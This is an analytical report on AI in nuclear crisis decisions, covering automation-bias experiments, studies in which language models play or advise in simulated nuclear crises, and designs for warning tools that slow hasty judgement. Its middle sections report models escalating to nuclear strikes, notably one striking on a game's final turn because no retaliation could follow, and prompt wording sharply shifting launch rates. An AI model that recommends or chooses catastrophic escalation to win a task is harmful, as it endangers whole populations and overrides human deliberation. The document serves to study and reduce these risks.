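The study, an undergraduate thesis summarised on an online forum, was small. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI and three among 34 without one, so the main result may depend on the choices of about eight people. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so people may have been deferring to expertise in general rather than to a machine. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how time pressure affected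 their decisions.

Real officers would presumably take more care than the volunteers, but they might also have used the software for years without seeing a serious mistake. The volunteers had only four practice rounds to learn to trust it.

### Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice that was sometimes wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

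People with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers after hearing from it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make an officer's judgement worse before further training improved it.

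Switching was sometimes the right choice, though, because the advice was often correct. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. So although the curve shows who relied on the AI, it's not clear which of them relied on it too much.

Participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit and better-hidden aircraft, and they always came last, so any of these could explain the difference. The time limit also seems to have applied to the first identification, so it restricted how long people had to look at the aircraft, not how long they had to check the advice.

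Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all the trials analysed and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

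The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when testing was still going on. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain this, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets also did much better in practice, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. However, the surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between.

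Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably too high, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and people who kept that answer weren't rejecting anything. The analysis is supposed to include only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 1,592.

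The evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice looks stronger. They were better at the task, so wrong advice would have contradicted their first answer more often and given them more chances to be misled.

### Believing the machine when it agrees

The same group can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, held for strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Groups worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times.

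In the first round, participants had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added automated warnings, which appeared before the group deliberated and showed where bias might enter but didn't recommend a decision.

Participants said that when the AI's output matched a group's expectations, people treated it as support for their view. One recalled, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". When it didn't match, they were more likely to set it aside than to explore why. Few groups described anyone asking what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Participants expected people who were unsure of themselves to rely on the system for an answer instead.

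Selective trust of this kind can make a usually accurate system harmful. Suppose a group wrongly suspects an attack and consults a system that is right 80 percent of the time. If the group accepts the system's answer only when it agrees with them, the system will strengthen their mistake one time in five and be ignored the other four. The group would have done better without it. The Vincennes crew behaved in much this way, accepting the code that suggested a fighter but missing the altitude, which didn't.

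Participants also thought that graphs and confidence intervals made the system's assessments look rigorous even when nobody could see the reasoning behind them. They thought the timing of an alert could set the pace of a discussion and determine what the group discussed next. A low estimated probability of war might tempt leaders to take more risks.

Authority in a group tended to go to whoever spoke confidently, and once members had provisionally agreed, they found it awkward to reopen the question. Participants also thought leaders would fear being blamed for hesitating more than for overreacting. An AI warning could add to that fear, since a leader who wrongly ignored it would have to explain why despite a written record of the warning.

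The workshop is useful for generating ideas but is weak evidence about how often these things happen. Pogrebna and Paul write in their summary that trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective", but the evidence in the report consists of participants' reflections, many about what real leaders might do. The report gives no figures for decisions in each round, so it can't show whether the bias warnings helped. Every group also met the same crisis in the same order, so practice could have explained any improvement in the third round.

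### When the machine supplies the story

Generative AI could influence leaders more deeply by writing the scenarios they use to think about a crisis. It can produce a detailed account of what an adversary intends, how the crisis will develop and which responses are available. Military planners have long used invented scenarios to prepare for surprises, and they don't normally treat them as forecasts. Software can make a vivid story look like a forecast by attaching a probability to it, and leaders may then prepare for one future when they should consider several.

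Critics worry about three effects. Leaders who repeatedly see simulations end in nuclear use may come to regard nuclear use as a normal possibility. Software may also present an ambiguous act as a clear sign of hostile intent. And if one country raises its alert level because of a simulation, its opponent may do the same, which would make the simulation look accurate.

Iran's retaliation against an American base in Qatar in 2025 illustrates the second problem. Iran calibrated the attack to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. A system that classified the event only as an attack on a base could have missed it. The published record may also lead software to overlook restraint, because historians and strategists write far more about wars and escalation than about crises that leaders quietly settled.

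The worry is plausible, since people judge a nuclear war more likely when they hear a story about how it might start. But the case for it rests mainly on older research about human judgement and on fictional examples. An experiment could test it directly by giving some groups generated scenarios and others a plain intelligence summary, then counting how many different explanations and responses each group proposed.

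AI-generated scenarios might also help leaders imagine more possibilities. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an opponent's point of view and see more room for restraint. A list of options might have helped the leaders of 1914. The effect probably depends on whether the software offers several competing accounts or a single polished one with a high probability attached.

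People don't always accept AI advice quickly. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players acting as leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. That delay would be worthwhile in a crisis lasting days.

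## How do language models behave in simulated crises with deadlines?

Researchers have put several large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through simulated nuclear crises. In the best-known study, a model that mostly held back in games without a deadline reached the threshold for nuclear use in every game with a fixed one. The other two models behaved much the same in both. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, so it isn't clear how much the deadline itself contributed.

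### Thirty ways to respond

In a typical simulation, a program sends the model a description of its country, its opponent and the crisis, with a list of possible actions. The model picks one and gives reasons. The program then works out the result and includes it in the next prompt. Each action has a score, which lets researchers measure how far a model escalated. This research grew quickly in 2024 with studies such as the wargame described in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024).

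*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known study. Its author, Kenneth Payne, is a professor of strategy at King's College London (Keith Payne, who ran the experiment with guns and hand tools, is a different person). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

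There were 30 actions. The models saw them only as descriptions, but each had a hidden value.

| Action | Hidden value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Threatening major cities and demanding surrender | 850 |
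| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright.

### What changed with a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won by then, victory went to the side with more territory.

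| Model | Games won, open-ended | Games won, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. Claude and Gemini were each about as aggressive with a deadline as without one, and Claude's results got worse mainly because GPT-5.2 had become a more dangerous opponent.

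In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, while losing, it chose several battlefield nuclear strikes, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. In another game, GPT-5.2 fired one nuclear weapon on the final turn and won. The reason it gave for firing was that "there is no future turn to recover".

That move made some sense under the rules, because if a game ends on turn 15, nobody can retaliate on turn 16. A real president who fires at a deadline still has to face whatever happens afterward.

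A deadline also affects a model differently from a person. It gives a president less time to think, but GPT-5.2 could write as much on the last turn as on the first. For the model, the deadline only changed the prompt's description of the consequences of holding back.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, which is a harder problem. The scenarios without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. In one of the scenarios with deadlines, the models were told that their opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but he thinks the deadline explains most of the change because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios.

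Payne's results give some support to both explanations. In the mildest deadline scenario, a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2's highest actions were between 450 and 725. That is well above its highest actions in most open-ended games, but below the 950 to 1,000 it reached when the prompt warned of a nuclear attack. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 received the same warning without an enforced deadline and still held back. Those rounds are closer to a fair comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

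In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) kept the deadline fixed and varied the score. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended launching when its side was level or ahead. When its side was losing and could win only by launching, it recommended a launch in 90 percent of runs. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, however, recommended launching more often when the scores were level than when its side was losing. Touchent didn't test a version without a final round, so the experiment can't show what effect the deadline had.

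### Where "95 percent" comes from

The figure of 95 percent from Payne's study refers to two different results. In the headline of King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Payne also reports that 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets.

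For the second figure, a game counts if either side reached 450 at least once, which happened in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went above 125.

Counting by game makes nuclear use look more common than counting by turn. Payne recorded 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also ended every game with such a move, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices. The 450 threshold also seems to include some threats. Threatening cities has a value of 850, so a model that jumped from conventional war to that threat would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons, even if it fired none.

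The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose an action valued at 125 or more, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Three of the models' moves reached the top of the ladder, and two of them were accidents that happened to GPT-5.2, including the battlefield strikes on turn 19. Payne (2026) acknowledges this in *Shall we play a game?*, writing that it happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". But his table of results still lists GPT-5.2 as reaching full-scale nuclear war in 14 percent of its games.

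The scoring also favoured escalation. A model gained ground by choosing a higher action than its opponent, and threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides attacked each other's cities on the same turn, so a model that attacked cities alone could win. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds alarming, but a concession in this game mostly brought a player closer to losing.

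These rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, because all three models played under them and GPT-5.2 was far more restrained than the others until it had a deadline. The differences between models are therefore better evidence of how the models behave than the overall rate of nuclear use is.

### The model, its reading or its orders?

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training, which rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. He thinks this created a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban, and that the prospect of certain defeat was enough to push the model past it. He can't check this without access to the training data.

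In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide data about models but little about how human leaders would behave.

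A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that escalation comes from the instructions instead. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

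League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. Still, their result raises another doubt about the deadline effect. In the race for minerals, Payne told the models that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything, which gave them a deadline and an explicit goal at the same time.

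### Asking for advice instead of a move

Like Singer, Payne doesn't expect governments to hand over the launch decision, and he worries more about models that advise people. But in his simulations the models played heads of state with assigned personalities. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, which may have encouraged some of the bluster. Payne replies that the models' patterns of behavior persisted when they swapped sides. Even so, a model playing an ambitious premier has a different task from one helping a staff officer compare options.

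Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models for recommendations in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a technology company. Their experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Each model answered each prompt five times.

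In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening force, or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Threatening to use them was much more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

The answers also varied between runs, and all five matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed.

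The models' recommendations varied greatly with the country named. Models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack.

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. They didn't test a deadline this way. The models also couldn't recommend asking for more information, which is often the best advice when an alarm might be false.

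### One model, three reputations

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results show how much depends on the test.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response for a real country | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Lead a country | Reached 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country | Reached 450 or more in 100% of games |
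| Touchent | Advise a country that could launch without retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one when answering a single question. But anyone who read only one of these studies would badly misjudge the model.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the rules. When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93 to 17 percent in the version with level scores. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries associations with the atomic bombings, which is plausible but hard to test. In the version where the model's side was already winning, an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised launches from 40 to 93 percent, even though the rest of the prompt was already in English. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in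 any language.

The results also come from particular versions of each model. Companies have since released newer versions, which may behave differently.

### Making a model less aggressive

Users can change a model's behaviour too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted a 2024 wargame in which one model runs eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chooses from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

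| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it worked here, but it mainly makes a model give its most likely answer more often. If that answer is to escalate, lowering the temperature could make the model escalate more reliably.

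Asking for thoughts about de-escalation worked best, and the model then took no nuclear actions. The subject a model is asked to think about seems to matter more than the requirement to think. Payne's models had to reflect and make a forecast before every move, and they still escalated while producing about 780,000 words of reasoning.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and a game without a deadline are weak evidence for that. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

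### Testing an adviser with the clock in the prompt

An officer who asks an AI tool for advice may type that the president must decide within seven minutes. Payne's results suggest that mentioning the deadline could by itself change some models' recommendations. The officer might not realise this, and a president who already felt rushed could take the recommendation as independent support for acting quickly.

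Testers can check for this directly by giving the tool the same briefing with no deadline, with an hour and with seven minutes. They would need to run each version many times. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time, a set of five runs will contain no such recommendation about one time in three, while a set of fifty will almost always contain at least one. Testers would also have to repeat the test whenever the model or its standing instructions changed.

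The tool's advice should sometimes change with the time left, because, as Frazier and Yu showed, it can be right to act on weaker evidence when time is running out. The test should therefore also vary what happens at the deadline. In one version the president might lose the silo missiles at minute 17, and in another, any chance to retaliate. A tool that recommends a launch equally often in both cases is responding to the deadline itself rather than to what the president would lose by waiting.

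## What would a tool that protects deliberation look like?

The way a tool presents its advice affects how hard people think about it. Showing an officer the sensor readings first gives them something to work out, rather than a conclusion such as "attack likely" to approve. Six design choices might encourage people to work through the evidence, and each responds to a failure in an earlier crisis, war or experiment.

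| Design choice | A failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|
| The user records a judgement before seeing the machine's | Volunteers launched on a reliable AI's advice although the indicators looked mild |
| Advice appears after a delay or on request | Officers in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target the software suggested |
| Evidence and disagreement come before any verdict | The Vincennes crew missed a rising altitude reading |
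| The screen gives the true deadline and marks what people can undo | A simulated president watched a clock run down to the loss of the silos, though submarines could retaliate later |
| A second assessment uses separate data | Test software put a realistic attack on the warning display in 1979 |
| Someone has the job of dissenting | Kennedy's advisers unanimously backed the Bay of Pigs invasion |

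The best evidence is for asking people to make their own judgment before they see the tool's advice. This reduces blind acceptance of bad advice, but it takes time and people don't like it much. The volunteers in the main experiments were also planning meals and treating imaginary aliens, tasks very different from nuclear decisions.

### Judging before the machine does

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

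Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer alone before seeing the advice and could then revise, or had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| Share who found the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
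| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing steps worked about equally well. They more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw its advice still did far better on those questions.

The overall score hardly changed, so the steps must also have lost some correct answers when the AI was right. By subtraction, thinking first gained about five correct answers per hundred questions where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the net gain is hardly worth the trouble. They don't matter equally in a launch decision, because wrongly starting a nuclear war is much worse than losing the silo missiles. A ship's crew facing a real missile might reasonably make the opposite choice.

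Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a ministry that asked its officers which version they preferred could easily buy a less protective one. These designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

Participants in that experiment were not under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) added it. Participants used a set of rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens, with an AI that recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some worked with two timers on the screen, one of which showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien.

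| When the advice appeared | Time per puzzle, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers | Followed poor advice, no timers | Followed poor advice, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 76 seconds | 41 seconds | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | 79 seconds | 55 seconds | 36% | 44% |

People under time pressure took 14 seconds longer when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, but they were much less likely to follow poor advice. Average scores were almost the same, at 76 and 74 percent, so Swaroop and colleagues consider immediate advice the better choice for people in a hurry. That makes sense in an emergency room with a queue of patients, but a president makes one decision, and the kind of mistake matters more than the average score.

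Removing the AI wasn't a good answer either. The timers cut the average score of people working alone from 66 to 51 percent, while people with AI advice lost only about three points.

The extra step mainly helped the half of participants who were most inclined to follow bad advice. In a version that mixed the types of advice, it raised their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent, while the other half took longer and improved little. In the smaller experiment, people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was gone. Crews who train only for the half-hour attack might likewise hurry in a crisis that lasts for days.

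### Does a slow answer make people think?

A pause could help even if the user has nothing to do during it. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, varied only the speed of an algorithm that helped people with simple visual tasks. When the algorithm answered more slowly, people followed it more if it was good and somewhat less if it was bad. In interviews, participants often said they used the wait to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

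However, people may also take slowness as a sign of poor quality. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) reports that people expect prediction to be hard for humans and easy for machines, so they don't see a machine's delay as a sign of care. An officer might take a blank screen for a fault. The tool should therefore show that it is holding back its estimate and when the estimate will appear. The "processing" message in the meal experiment was fake, and officers who discovered a trick like that might stop believing the tool's other messages.

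Newer studies make forcing steps look less dependable. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. This is worrying because predicting violence from unclear signs is closer to judging an enemy's intentions than counting carbohydrates is.

Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people who had formed a strong opinion on first reading a long text later overrode the AI's correct suggestion. The Vincennes crew had a strong opinion too. It might help to ask officers for a range of probabilities and the one report that would change their minds, instead of a yes or no.

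Officers should also be able to answer "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people gave that answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7 percent. In a missile alarm, "I don't know" may be an officer's most useful answer before the radar data arrives, so the tool should record that answer before showing any advice.

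The wording of the question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions seemed to bring no improvement and may have done harm. This suggests that a warning tool should ask one question, perhaps "What is this assessment taking for granted?", rather than present a long checklist.

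### Evidence, deadlines and a second opinion

Putting evidence before the verdict seems right, but longer explanations don't necessarily help. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In the meal experiment, stating the AI's confidence did no better than an explanation alone. One line showing that the aircraft had been climbing since take-off could have helped the Vincennes crew, who had no time to read a long account of how the computer weighed its data.

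The tool also needs limits on what it assesses. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predictions based on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions of what people will do, and recommends extra scrutiny for the latter. A warning screen could therefore give an impact point with some confidence and leave the enemy's intentions to the analysts.

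A clock is harder to design. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) notes that time pressure can sharpen concentration but can also cause anxiety and errors. People in the alien experiment could ignore the 60-second limit without penalty, yet it still made them follow poor advice more often. So a countdown to when staff would like an answer could do harm. It would be safer to show each option's deadline and whether the option is reversible. A president would learn much more from "Silo missiles: order by minute 17, no recall" and "Submarines: available after impact" than from a single countdown. The experiments here didn't test such a display, though Weiner's survey suggests that people notice options more when someone lists them.

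For the second assessment, *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. That guards against flaws in the training data but not against a faulty satellite feed that all the models use, so the assessments need separate sensors too. Higgins also wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails, which means crews have to practise without it.

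### Who should disagree?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that appointed devil's advocates often don't believe what they are arguing, and that they risk being excluded when they challenge powerful people. Researchers have tried giving the role to software because it has no career to protect.

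The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three people made a hiring decision. Each member held facts that the others lacked, and groups could find the best of three candidates only by sharing them. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too easily. The model had no access to the right answer. Of the groups with this help, 56.5 percent chose correctly, compared with 32.6 percent of those without it.

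The experiment tested all three kinds of help together, so we can't tell how much the devil's advocacy contributed. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from agreeing more, which isn't always desirable in a crisis. But when the model spoke to the whole group, members also revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average instead of 1.7, and a crisis team needs its members to share what only they know.

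Lee and colleagues studied rank, which matters more in a command post than in a group of equals. They formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who was under pressure to conform. Counterarguments from an AI made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. When the junior could also send objections privately for the AI to reword and post as its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. One junior quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) welcomed the AI's support: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the AI was a waste of energy if it didn't change the decision.

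A sensible arrangement might use both software and a named officer with direct access to the president. The software could raise an objection early, which makes disagreement normal, and the officer could decide whether to pursue it. President Carter could hold meetings without Vance because no procedure required the dissenter to be on the line.

### Ten minutes, two tools

Suppose in a tense week officers already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. At minute 0 a satellite reports four missiles rising from the sea. The president has to give an order by minute 10 to save the silo missiles. A ground station repeats the alarm, but it is only relaying the satellite's data. An independent radar can report at minute 6. The sensors are as reliable as those in the earlier example, so the satellite report alone raises the chance of an attack to 50 percent.

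One tool leads with a recommendation and calculates 99 percent because it wrongly counts the ground station as a second sensor. The other follows the six design choices.

| Minute | Recommendation first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows "Attack: 99%" and recommends a strike | Shows one satellite alarm, a radar report due at minute 6 and a deadline at minute 10 |
| 1 | An officer reads the recommendation to the president | An officer and an adviser each record an estimate or "can't tell yet" |
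| 2 | Advisers discuss which targets to hit | Shows its own estimate, 50%, and that the ground station is repeating the satellite |
| 3 | The president orders the strike | The president sends up the bombers, which can turn back |
| 4 | The war room prepares the order | The dissenter makes the case for a false alarm |
| 6 | The radar sees nothing | The radar sees nothing, and the estimate falls to 1% |
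| 8 | The first missiles leave | The president recalls the bombers |

With the recommending tool, the radar report arrives two minutes before the first missiles leave, assuming Blair's figure of five minutes between a decision and a launch. Someone could still stop the strike in those two minutes, but nobody is assigned to do it.

The comparison is a little unfair, because only one tool makes the counting error. If the evidence-first tool made it too, its screen would show 99 percent at minute 2. But the president would have several chances to catch the mistake, because by then two people would have written down lower figures, the sources would be listed on the screen, and everyone would know that a radar report was four minutes away.

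If the attack were real, the radar would probably confirm it at minute 6, and the president would have four minutes left to order a response on much better evidence. If the radar couldn't report until minute 11, no screen design would solve the problem, and the president would have to act on a 50 percent chance or rely on the submarines.

### Skipped pauses, stale warnings and lost minutes

People may drop the pause when they need it most. American rules already let a site commander drop the second button press for regional warnings in a crisis, and a Patriot officer ended a deliberate delay without realising that a missile would fire. A pause is easier to keep if it uses time that people would spend waiting anyway. In Blair's timetable, officers take about five minutes to reach the president and dial in advisers, and the warning team could record its estimates during that time. The tool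 should still have an emergency bypass, which might require two people and leave a record. If crews use the bypass in half their exercises, the step is too slow and the designers should change it.

Warnings can also become routine. American teams once conferred about possible threats twice a week, and after a hundred such conferences an officer could answer the tool's question without reading it. The bias warnings that the European Leadership Network tried in its workshop would face the same problem. The experiments were too short to show much about this, since the meal study took people about 15 minutes and the alien study less than 40. Córdova and colleagues had their model rate the usefulness of each interruption from 0 to 100 and interrupt only when the rating was above 70. A warning tool could similarly ask its question only when the sensors disagree about an alarm. Crews might then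 assume that an alarm is sound whenever the tool doesn't question it, so exercises should include some errors that the tool misses.

The most serious objection is that a delay will kill people when the machine is right. That is true for missile defence, where an interceptor fired late may miss, and for telling people to take shelter. A tool should pass on those warnings immediately and pause only before irreversible steps. Nuclear retaliation is different, because it can't stop warheads already in flight. For a country whose nuclear forces couldn't survive a first strike, the pause would still have to be very short, and protecting its weapons better would help more than improving the tool.

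### Who would require these designs?

Armed forces that want speed are unlikely to buy slower tools unless someone insists. One possible legal basis for this is "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires people to have enough information and time to exercise judgement, as well as the formal power to decide. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) propose extending it to software that only gives advice. Decision-makers would have to be able to check whether what the system detects is real, form an informed view of its recommendations and judge the likely effects of acting on them. The paper recommends systems that slow down high-stakes decision points, clear responsibility at each level of command and training in scepticism. Its preferred route is a treaty, with national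 doctrine and military manuals as the fallback.

Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that AI can provide extra time in nuclear warning, because checking its answer may take as long as the software saved. This is a strong argument against a tool that gives only a verdict, but a weaker one against a tool that points an officer to a radar reading that takes five seconds to check.

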